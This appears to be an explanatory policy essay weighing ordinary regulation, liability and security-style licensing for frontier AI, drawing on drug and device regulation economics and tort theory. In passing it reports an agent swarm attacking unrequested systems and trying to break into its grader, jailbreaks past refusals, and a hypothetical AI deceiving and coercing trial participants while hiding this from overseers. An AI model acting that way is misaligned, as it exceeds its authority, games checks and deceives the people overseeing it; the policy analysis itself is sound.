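# Does extinction risk from advanced AI justify national-security style controls?

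## How does regulating an industry differ from controlling a dangerous technology?

Governments give most industries a fair amount of freedom but strictly control a few technologies. A furniture maker can sell a new chair without asking permission, though it can be sued if the chair collapses. A company that wants to enrich uranium needs permission before it starts, and inspectors track the material from then on. Lawmakers, economists and AI developers disagree about which approach suits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The case for strict control often rests on the claim that the technology might kill everyone.

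An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, using large amounts of data and computing power ("compute"), until the model does well across many tasks. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough compute can run the model. Some developers guard their weights and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The frontier shifts from month to month. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold for size or training compute. Its definition includes agents, which are systems that developers build on top of models to carry out many-step tasks using tools, with little human intervention. A regulator needs a more precise boundary, since a licence has to apply to something definite.

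### The dangers in question

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that humanity would survive. Writers often treat the two as one, and the World Internet Conference puts "catastrophic and existential risks" in a single category. But the warnings differ considerably in severity. Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. In September 2026 Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*). That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a smaller disaster in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which a swarm of AI agents takes over the internet and does perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Nearly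 everyone might survive such a catastrophe.

The two main routes to either outcome are misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using AI to do deliberate harm. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software, or explain how to grow a pathogen, gives one person skills that used to require a trained team. Much of this ability is dual-use, meaning it has civilian as well as destructive uses. The bank's own engineers, for example, want to find the same flaws. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways that people cannot stop or correct. An incident in July 2026 resembled this on a small scale. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei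 worries about more capable agents with the same tendencies.

Misuse and loss of control call for different precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei ties the risk of misuse to the safeguards that developers build and test, and the risk of loss of control to how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The evidence is also uneven. The World Internet Conference finds that misuse already does visible harm, while researchers still poorly understand what could trigger the worst outcomes.

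On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on companies to slow the pace at which they improve AI, because AI now does a growing part of the work of building the next AI and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what could go wrong. He wanted time for safety work to catch up, with outside evaluators to confirm that it had, and he said this did not mean halting. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him the same day, going by the dates in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Musk's reply was only three words long, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. On September 14 President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". He argued that limits on AI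 would please only China, that a strong and smart president is all the guardrail AI needs, and that industry leaders never ask for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The point about China concerns the downside of restraint, and it would hold whether or not the danger is real. The point about bankruptcy arguably supports the warnings, since a company that asks for rules against its own interest probably believes what it says. The more common suspicion is that large firms want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Trump softened a little that day, telling a conference by phone that "we have to be a little bit careful" but that this didn't mean stopping an industry, according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*.

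"Regulation" in that exchange could mean anything from an annual audit to a ban, so it helps to fix the two ends.

### Two regimes

Ordinary regulation, which applies to most industries, consists of liability for harm, product standards, disclosure rules and competition law. Security controls are the kind of rules governments use for weapons and dangerous materials. They include licences required before acting, export limits, secrecy, vetting of staff and users, and criminal penalties. The two differ in five ways.

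| | Ordinary regulation | Security controls |
|---|---|---|
| Default | A firm may act unless a rule forbids it | Nobody may act without a licence |
| Burden of proof | The state or the victim must show harm or a breach | The applicant must show that the activity is safe enough |
| Timing | The state acts mostly after harm | The state acts before anything has happened |
| Secrecy | Standards and recalls are public | Designs, test results and many official decisions are secret |
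| Cost of a violation | Damages, fines, a recall | Loss of the licence, prison |

American consumer products sit near the first end. A company can put a new toaster on sale without asking the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency in charge. The sale becomes unlawful if the toaster violates one of the agency's safety rules or corrective orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*. Industry writes most of the standards, and the law usually requires the agency to defer to them. To force a recall, the agency generally has to hold a hearing first, and the company can then challenge the order in federal court, so officials usually try to negotiate (Congressional Research Service, 2018). Companies must report a safety defect within 24 hours of discovering it, and PolicyRisk puts the top civil penalty for related violations at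 $17.15 million. CPSC says it can also ban products in certain circumstances, and the statutes provide for some criminal penalties.

By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes a broad category of nuclear information secret by default. The category is called restricted data, and according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, it covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Officials can remove data from the category only if it can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security", according to the statute as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2162*. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On that reading, a physicist who works out something about bomb design without ever seeing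 a government document already holds a secret, and no official has to show that the idea is dangerous. Someone who passes such data on with intent to injure the United States can go to prison for life.

Of the five differences, the burden of proof probably matters most for AI. If experts can't tell whether a model is dangerous, ordinary regulation allows its release and security controls block it. The dangers of toasters and plutonium are understood well enough that either regime would handle most cases tolerably. Experts know much less about the dangers of frontier AI, so the choice of regime largely settles whether a particular model can be released before anyone has looked at it.

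### One model under both regimes

Suppose a company in San Francisco plans a new model, larger than any before it.

Under ordinary regulation, a company can rent the compute, hire engineers from wherever it can find them, and start training without telling any agency. Some months later, its own testers find that the model is very good at breaking into computer networks. The company decides whether to train the model to refuse such requests, delay the release, or carry on. Its lawyers will warn that the testers' emails could later be used in court, and a disclosure law might require it to publish a summary of the tests. Then it releases the model by selling access or publishing the weights.

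Three months later, criminals find a prompt that gets past the model's refusals and use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues. It has to show that the company was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage, which may be hard when the criminals also used other tools. A regulator opens an inquiry and orders a fix, and the company contests the order while continuing to sell. Eventually the company pays damages or a fine and repairs the product, and its competitors, having followed the case, repair theirs. But if the company published the model's weights, copies of the unrepaired model remain on other people's machines and nobody can recall them.

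Under full security controls, the government is involved earlier, because the company needs approval before it trains or releases anything. Its first application covers the training run, since the planned compute, counted in operations, exceeds a legal limit. The application describes what the model will probably be able to do and how the company will guard it. The company has to persuade officials that the model won't be dangerous, and they may refuse without showing that it would be. Every engineer goes through a background check. Foreign engineers are also subject to export controls, which require a licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to share them with foreign nationals. Explaining the design to a Canadian colleague in the San Francisco office counts as an export.

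Under national-security style controls, training takes place in a guarded building, on machines with no internet connection. An engineer who copies the weights to a laptop commits a crime, even if no harm follows. (For comparison, a wilful breach of existing US export law can bring up to twenty years in prison.) If testers discover that the model is good at breaking into networks, they report it to the government, which classifies the finding. Outside researchers never learn of it, and nor does a rival firm whose model has the same ability.

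Release requires a second approval. Officials allow the company to serve only vetted customers, who must keep records of use, and any customer abroad needs an export licence. The company may not publish the weights. The attack on the hospital probably doesn't happen, or the criminals have to use something weaker. But the hospital isn't on the list of vetted customers either, so its staff can't use the model to find security holes in their network. If someone discovers a flaw in the model, the government suspends the licence that afternoon, and the company can contest the decision afterwards.

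### A range, and two meanings of "national security"

Neither version describes how the United States treats AI today. It has no mandatory national framework for AI companies, as Scribner noted in September 2026, and most rules for other products lie somewhere between the extremes. For example, manufacturers of children's products must test them before sale, retest them periodically and after any change that could matter, and certify the results, according to *Consumer Product Safety*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye. These duties apply before any child is harmed, as they would under security controls, but the manufacturer doesn't have to wait for official approval.

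A policy can also resemble industry regulation on some of the five lines and weapons control on others. Since June 2026 the federal government has had a voluntary scheme for reviewing new AI models, with up to 30 days of access before release. On default, burden of proof and penalties, this is about as light as a rule can be. But the government kept the rulebook confidential, which smaller AI developers disliked, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which urged the president to make the text public. The scheme combines the permissiveness of consumer law with some of the secrecy of weapons law, and a small company can't easily prepare for a review whose criteria it hasn't read.

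The phrase "national security" causes some of the confusion because it can mean either the reason for a rule or the kind of rule. One federal statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines it as "the national defense and foreign relations of the United States", which covers what to protect but not how. In October 2026 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a federal AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Although an intelligence chief leads it, the task force spent early December setting dates for an accord that six companies had signed at the White House on September 29. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight are voluntary, according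 to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These commitments are less strict than a toymaker's duties, though the companies have promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Extinction risk can be a reason for rules of any kind. Someone who takes it seriously might want heavier liability, compulsory insurance, published test results, licences or an outright ban, depending on what they think would work. Amodei's plan combines industry regulation with security controls. Its first step, outside evaluators who work inside the company with an employee's access, copies a practice from banking supervision. Its third, as he restated it in November, pairs talks with China on AI safety with "holding the line on export controls". Governments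 can also impose security controls for reasons other than extinction risk. In June 2026, three months before the president called the takeover claim a hoax, his Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from an Anthropic model. According to Mondaq (2026), the reason was reports that users could bypass the model's guardrails and create cybersecurity threats.

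## Why do economists often oppose rules made before harm is shown?

Economists usually start from the view that a firm should be free to act unless someone can name a market failure that a rule would correct. A market failure occurs when people pursuing their own interests leave everyone worse off than they need be. A factory that pays nothing for the smoke it blows over a town makes too much smoke, and patients who can't tell a good drug from a useless one buy too many useless ones. Extinction risk from AI resembles the smoke, because a company that risks everyone's lives keeps the profit if things go well and bears only a tiny share of the loss if they don't. An economist can accept all this and still oppose early rules, because rules have drawbacks too, and officials who write them before any harm has occurred may make mistakes that are hard to see and slow to undo.

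### The case for waiting

Officials usually know less about a new technology than the people building it, and nobody knows much about how customers will use it. A rule written at that stage rests on guesses and tends to stay in force after they are out of date. Soft contact lenses are a modest example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had them in its strictest class of medical devices. After deciding internally to move them to a less strict class, it took about ten years to announce the change (Rogers, *Regulating the Innovators*, 2025). The lighter rules then helped bring about a new lens whose patent was worth an estimated $930 million.

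Waiting to regulate also lets engineers learn how a product fails by watching it fail, and small early failures can teach them this with little harm. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 could count as an example, since it did little damage and alerted the whole industry to a tendency that laboratory tests might have missed. Controls strict enough to prevent every such incident would also have kept the industry from learning about the tendency this way.

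Another reason is that industries can shape the rules that govern them. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry normally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A few large firms can each gain or lose a lot of money from a rule, so they pay lobbyists and experts to influence it, while millions of customers lose only a few dollars each and don't bother. The result may be a licence that mainly keeps newcomers out. People now call this regulatory capture, though according to Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Stigler's article never used the phrase. A critique in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in the article, the first being that Stigler "overclaims", and it is indeed hard to explain a law against dumping waste in rivers as a benefit to the chemical industry. Sam Peltzman,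 an economist who built on Stigler's work, defends a milder version, in which rules that make people safer on balance can still reduce competition because large firms can absorb the administrative costs and small ones often can't. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms, which aimed to make banks safer but were followed by many smaller banks leaving the market.

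Finally, the harm caused by delay is hard to see. A patient injured by a bad drug can be identified and may sue, while a patient who dies because a good drug arrived two years late usually never learns that it could have arrived sooner. Officials have a reason to be too cautious because they get blamed for the harm bad drugs cause but not for deaths caused by delay.

### The drug law of 1962

Much of the best evidence on these points comes from medicine, where Congress once changed the default much as some people now propose for AI. Under a 1938 law, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it unless the agency objected within a fixed period. The 1962 amendments also required proof that the drug worked and barred sales until the agency approved it, however long that took.

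Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether the 1962 amendments to US drug law left patients better off. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never sold before) a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. Something else might have caused the fall, so Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a simple model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 without the amendments. Peltzman attributed the whole gap, about 25 drugs a year, to the amendments.

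To find out whether the 25 drugs lost each year would have been useful, Peltzman estimated the consumer surplus from new drugs, which is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. By his estimate, one year's new drugs yielded a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million a year after it. Because a good drug keeps helping people for a long time, he treated the $42 million difference as a loss that recurs every year forever, and discounted it at 10 percent. That gives 42 / 0.10, or $420 million, lost for every year the law stayed in force.

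Peltzman weighed this against the money that patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. If advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, they should have abandoned the bad drugs as they gained experience, and the market share of new drugs should have shrunk. But new chemical entities from 1960 to 1962 held an average of 8.3 percent of their markets both one year and three years after launch. He estimated the waste in the first year at only $0.4 million. The net loss came to between $330 million and $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

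Peltzman also looked at assessments by the American Medical Association, whose reviewers doubted the effectiveness or value of 16 of the 80 drugs they assessed from 1960 to 1962 and 9 of the 94 they assessed from 1964 to 1970. The drop may reflect some improvement, but he estimated that waste took about the same share of the benefits in both periods. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same data as the FDA's case-by-case review.

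Peltzman's model attributed everything it couldn't explain to regulation, though doctors and companies may have grown warier after the thalidomide scandal of 1961, and chemists may have run out of easy discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, used Britain as a comparison. British firms had access to the same science and lived through the same scandal, but they didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The researchers treated the British trend as the effect of everything except regulation, and estimated that the 1962 law had multiplied the cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total rise in costs. Peltzman probably overstated the effect,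 but this better-designed study still found a large one, using assumptions chosen to err on the low side.

The estimate of waste looks weaker. The 1962 law also ordered a review of the drugs that had reached the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Thirty panels of experts from the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the companies' data, and FDA eventually judged about a third of the drugs ineffective, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. The agency has an interest in that conclusion, and its finding covers different products from Peltzman's, which mostly counted new chemicals. Most new products at the time were combinations of existing drugs, which the medical association's reviewers often criticized. Still, if doctors went on prescribing useless drugs for years, a steady market share doesn't show that a drug works. This weakens the argument that people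 will learn from experience what regulators can't foresee, because they can do so only when they can tell whether the product is working.

Peltzman's article also leaves out drug safety, which is the closer parallel to AI. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in more than 40 countries, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it in the United States because the company's evidence was too weak. She didn't know that it harmed fetuses, but the 1938 law required the company to show that it was safe. The FDA later linked 17 American cases to the drug's distribution to nearly 20,000 patients before any approval. In an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the 1962 law would have done little to prevent the tragedy and has led to "six decades of lost lives" because companies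 developed fewer good drugs. Both accounts could be right, since demanding evidence of safety before sale may have done more good than harm even if demanding evidence of effectiveness didn't.

Later work on delay mostly supports the economists. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the benefit of earlier access was equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs that the agency approved under the scheme and later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The comparison is rough because the researchers converted the gains from dollars instead of counting them in patients. It also compares fast review with slow review, so it is weak evidence about having no review. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*,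 found "unprecedented net benefits" from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. Mulligan adds that many people waiting for an approved treatment use unapproved ones that may be neither safe nor effective, a harm that regulators tend to miss.

### Who can afford approval

Medical devices offer a more recent test that also bears on Peltzman's point about small firms. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices need approval backed by clinical evidence, at an average cost to the firm of $75 million. For Class II, the firm usually has to show that its device is much like one already on sale, which costs $24 million and takes ten months. Class I requires little more than registering the factory. Both cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young firms, which had some reason to overstate them.

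Rogers compared types of devices that FDA moved from Class III to the more lightly regulated Class II with similar devices that it left alone. After the change, patents and applications rose by 140 to 315 percent, and the number of firms entering the business for the first time rose by 600 percent. Innovation increased most among small and inexperienced firms. These percentages start from small numbers. Fiedler, discussing an earlier version of the study in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, noted a rise of 2.3 new devices a year from a base of 0.5.

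Surprisingly, serious injuries and malfunctions didn't rise significantly after the move to Class II, and they fell when FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I. Rogers argues that the agency's clearance had given manufacturers a defence in court. Once they lost it, they took more care, especially the larger ones, which couldn't escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. A licence for AI models might likewise give a developer a defence against the hospital that sues it, unless lawmakers prevent this.

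But Rogers studied established products and doesn't extend the result to new ones. While engineers are still learning how a device can fail, lighter review may increase both innovation and danger. Rogers calls review before sale a "compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking innovations", and frontier AI is more like those innovations than like established products such as contact lenses.

### The case applied to AI

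Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has taken the argument to Congress several times. He favours "permissionless innovation", under which developers may build and release new things without asking permission, and governments deal with harms as they appear. In *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), he warned that American AI companies "risk getting squeezed" between "overzealous European regulation" and rules made by the states. In the full text of that statement, *Adam Thierer Testimony*, he criticised "fear-based regulatory policies" and said Europe had "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation". Europe's rules may well have harmed its technology sector, but Europe also has less venture capital and a market divided by language, and Thierer's comparison doesn't separate these causes as the British comparison did for drugs.

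In April 2025, Thierer suggested that Congress consider a moratorium on AI rules, modelled on an earlier ten-year moratorium on certain internet taxes, according to R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*. But that September he also asked Congress to "act promptly" on AI policy, since each of the fifty states might otherwise write its own rules (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).

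Delay could be very costly if AI turns out to be as useful as its developers expect. If AI eventually raised American output, now roughly $30 trillion a year, by 2 percent, a rule that postponed the whole gain by one year would cost about $600 billion. That is more than a thousand times Peltzman's annual figure for drugs, before adjusting for inflation. A rule that applied only to the newest models would cost much less, because people could keep using the models already on sale and would lose only the improvement. Estimates of the costs of AI regulation often depend on whether a rule would delay the whole gain or only the improvement from newer models.

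Compliance costs raise Peltzman's problem of scale because they burden small companies more than large ones. If approval of a frontier model cost $75 million, as much as approval of a Class III medical device, a company that spends billions on data centres could easily afford it. A company with twenty employees would probably give up or build on a larger company's model.

It is unclear how many economists would apply the general case to frontier AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026, but it asked them to forecast what AI will do to the economy, not to say how AI should be governed. Nearly 200 economists and AI leaders have since signed a statement that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that governments should prepare for the economic effects, according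 to the Washington Examiner's *Top economists and AI leaders warn of 'unprecedented transformation'*, but someone could sign such a statement and still oppose licences. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Michael Spence, as well as executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, CDO Magazine reports.

The presence of those executives raises Stigler's suspicion again. If approval is expensive, the companies best able to pay for it have a reason to want it. A GZERO Media commentary, published after the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, suggested two further motives. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public while spending huge sums, much of them borrowed, and talk of all-powerful models excites investors. Both companies were also struggling to finance and build data centres fast enough, so a slower race would have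 suited them. The commentary accepted that some of the concern was genuine and called for an international AI regulator modelled on a central bank.

The labs essentially reply that the danger is real, and the outside evaluators Amodei proposed would work inside his own company too. Some of the alarm also came from people with less to gain. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, publicly resigned that month because he believed AI companies were "gambling with our lives", which was unlikely to raise the value of any shares he held.

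This doesn't rule out self-interest on the companies' part. A resident evaluator would be a minor expense for Anthropic and possibly a serious one for a small rival. But a company can profit from a true warning, so its motives are fairly weak evidence about the size of the danger. They matter more for judging the details of a rule. A rule whose costs rise with the danger of the model puts little burden on a small developer of harmless models, while one that costs every developer the same large sum gives the biggest companies an advantage, whether or not they planned it.

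### What the case assumes

Peltzman could rely on the market to separate good drugs from useless ones because the harm he measured was limited. Patients wasted money, doctors had several years to notice, and companies could withdraw the product. The wider argument for waiting holds only if similar conditions are met. The worst early mistake must do less harm than early rules would do by delaying benefits. People must notice the harm while they can still act, and someone must be able to correct the product or compensate the victims.

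Most uses of AI meet these conditions well enough. If a model gives bad tax advice, identifiable people lose specific amounts of money, and courts know how to handle the dispute. Those who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, think the conditions will continue to hold. The conditions are harder to meet once a dangerous model's weights are public and cannot be recalled. Extinction would meet none of them, because there would be no survivors to compensate and no chance to try again.

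Economists' methods don't always favour leniency. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated how strict a drug trial should be to minimize the expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones. The usual standard allows a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that has no effect. For pancreatic cancer, which is deadly and had no existing therapy, the best figure was 27.9 percent, so the usual standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was too lenient. The same calculation for a frontier model would weigh the benefits lost by holding back a safe model against the harm done by releasing a dangerous one. If that harm might include extinction, the answer depends heavily on how likely extinction is and what value, if any, to put on the loss.

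## Why might ordinary rules fail against extinction?

Economists tend to prefer liability to other ordinary rules. It leaves a firm free to act and to choose its own precautions, while giving it a reason to prevent any harm it expects to pay for. Liability works this way only under certain conditions, which Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out in the 1980s.

### Four factors

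In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) asked when a society should rely on lawsuits after accidents and when it should rely on safety rules before them. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to run. He thought existing practice was broadly sensible, with lawsuits used for typical accidents and direct rules for serious hazards to health and the environment.

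Liability has an advantage over regulation here because a frontier developer knows what went into its model and how the model behaved in internal tests, while officials mostly learn what the developer tells them. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), shows that officials who can't tell which firms are more dangerous set one standard suited to the average, so safe firms take too much care and dangerous firms too little. This problem matters less for frontier AI than for an industry like trucking, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and an agency could study each one. The developers' own knowledge is also limited, since they can't say how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

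Administrative costs are a weak basis for choosing between liability and inspection. Courts act only after an accident, while a government pays its inspectors every year, so liability looks cheap when accidents are rare. But it is expensive once they happen. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Inspection would also be a small expense for advanced AI, since reviewing a few models a year would cost little compared with the billions that companies spend on them.

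Liability is a weaker check on AI developers when lawsuits against them are unlikely to succeed. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that courts sometimes can't determine causation even in controlled medical settings, and expects more trouble with AI systems that act on their own in many fields, unless developers keep thorough records. Even with good records, courts wouldn't hold developers liable for some of the harms they contribute to. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese labs learn from them, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and its rushed system hurts someone. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable for that injury, even though its release helped set off the race.

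If injurers escape liability only some of the time, courts can compensate by raising the damages. When one polluter in four ends up paying, a court that quadruples the award restores the incentive to avoid harm. After an extinction nobody could sue, so raising the damages would not restore that incentive.

### A firm with $1 trillion to lose

The remaining factor is whether the injurer can pay. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it has done. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell observes that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

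Even companies as rich as the leading AI developers may have too little to lose to take worthwhile precautions against a catastrophe. In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is developing a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a pandemic that does $100 trillion of harm, and a $5 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.9 percent. The precaution would reduce the expected harm to society by $100 billion, 20 times what it costs. But the firm can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss would fall by only $1 billion, and it would do better to skip the precaution. If the pandemic were ten times worse, the benefit to society would be ten times larger, but the firm would still gain only $1 billion from the precaution.

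The true limit is probably lower than $1 trillion, because a company's market value is mostly a forecast of profits, which a disaster would wipe out. Victims would also have to share what was left with other creditors. Anthropic, for example, has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, mostly under contracts it can't cancel.

The example assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable, and Shavell shows that this reduces the problem. Suppose the court would consider the $5 billion precaution reasonable and sufficient. The firm would then take the precaution, because doing so frees it from liability and avoids an expected loss of $10 billion (1 percent of $1 trillion). But the court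 has to know which precautions are reasonable. Weil argues that negligence law would require only well-established safety practices, and nobody yet knows which practices would make the most capable systems safe.

With extinction, the choice between the two rules stops mattering, because no court would survive to enforce either and the firm's expected legal bill is zero. Its directors would die too, which gives them a reason to take care even without any law. But that reason covers only their own lives, and a director who expects a rival to build the same system next year may see little point in holding back. In Shavell's 1983 model, which includes this extreme, safety rules alone do as well as rules and lawsuits together when the chance of a lawsuit or the firm's assets are low enough. In milder cases where liability is still too weak, using both works best. A frontier developer probably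 needs both for most of the harm it could do, but only rules that apply beforehand can deter it from causing extinction.

### No second attempt

The case for waiting also relies on people learning from mistakes, as Congress did when it rewrote the drug law after thalidomide. After an extinction, nobody would be left to change the rules. Humanity's survival so far isn't very reassuring either, because anyone looking back would see the same record whether the risk had been tiny or large.

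By contrast, a legislature can repeal a rule that turns out to be too strict, even if that takes as long as the FDA's ten years over contact lenses. The delay can still do permanent harm, because people may die waiting for a drug that AI would have discovered. Those who stress irreversibility sometimes forget these deaths. But a society that has been too cautious can notice and change course.

Extinction is irreversible, which is a good reason to act on weaker evidence than usual, but irreversibility can't show how likely extinction is. The argument is also easy to overuse, because one can imagine many technologies causing extinction, and a rule against ever taking such a risk would forbid them all.

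People might also learn what they need to know from smaller failures that come first, as they did to some extent from the Hugging Face incident. But a system that concealed its aims until it could do a great deal of harm would give no such warning.

### Who pays for safety research

Even a firm that feared a lawsuit would spend too little on safety research. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil describes such research as a public good, because one developer's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others, and it is hard to use an idea without others learning it. Suppose a method for detecting when a model is lying would cost $3 billion to develop and be worth $1 billion to each of five companies. Together they would gain $5 billion, but no company will spend $3 billion to gain $1 billion, and each would rather another company paid. Developing the method would also take engineers away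 from work on the next product.

Caution has a similar problem, because care by four companies saves nobody if a fifth causes an extinction. Weil accepts that liability alone can't fix the shortage of research, and suggests prizes and public subsidies. He also thinks a winner-take-all race may distort companies' choices in ways that neither liability nor subsidies would correct.

### Charging for near misses

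The best attempt to make liability work against extinction risk is Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He concedes that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, so he would charge developers for the risk of such a disaster when a smaller accident reveals it.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug then does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, which the developer must also pay in punitive damages,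 at $20 million per participant. A company that foresees such awards has a reason to worry about deceptive systems in general.

Weil would combine this with strict liability, which already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. He would also require insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous abilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer, or raise enough capital to insure itself, couldn't deploy the model. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go toward losses he would never have had to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a premium based on risk makes the firm pay for the expected loss before any accident. But if the insurer can't see how careful the firm is, the firm has less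 to fear from an accident than it did without insurance and may become more careless.

Punitive damages face considerable legal obstacles. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award them, and dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. The award in the example is 200 times larger. Weil thinks that state courts or legislatures could change the doctrine. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, replies that the change would affect all of tort law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout also expects courts' estimates of the risk to vary widely, and suspects that companies would consider good lawyers a less risky investment than safety measures. A 0.02 percent chance gives an award of $200 million and a 2 percent chance gives $20 billion, so small differences in the estimate matter a lot. Weil answers that every policy against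 AI risk relies on some such estimate, and that a jury has at least seen the system fail. This is a fair point when the alternative is regulation, but a regulator can often act on a rough guess, while a jury has to name a sum.

Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to awards without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledged this in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would base awards partly on how far preventing the small harm also prevents the large one. A harder problem is that near misses may be rare. If only one dangerous deployment in ten leads to such a lawsuit, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the court would have to multiply the award by ten. As Weil says, the scheme fails if no dangerous deployment leads to one.

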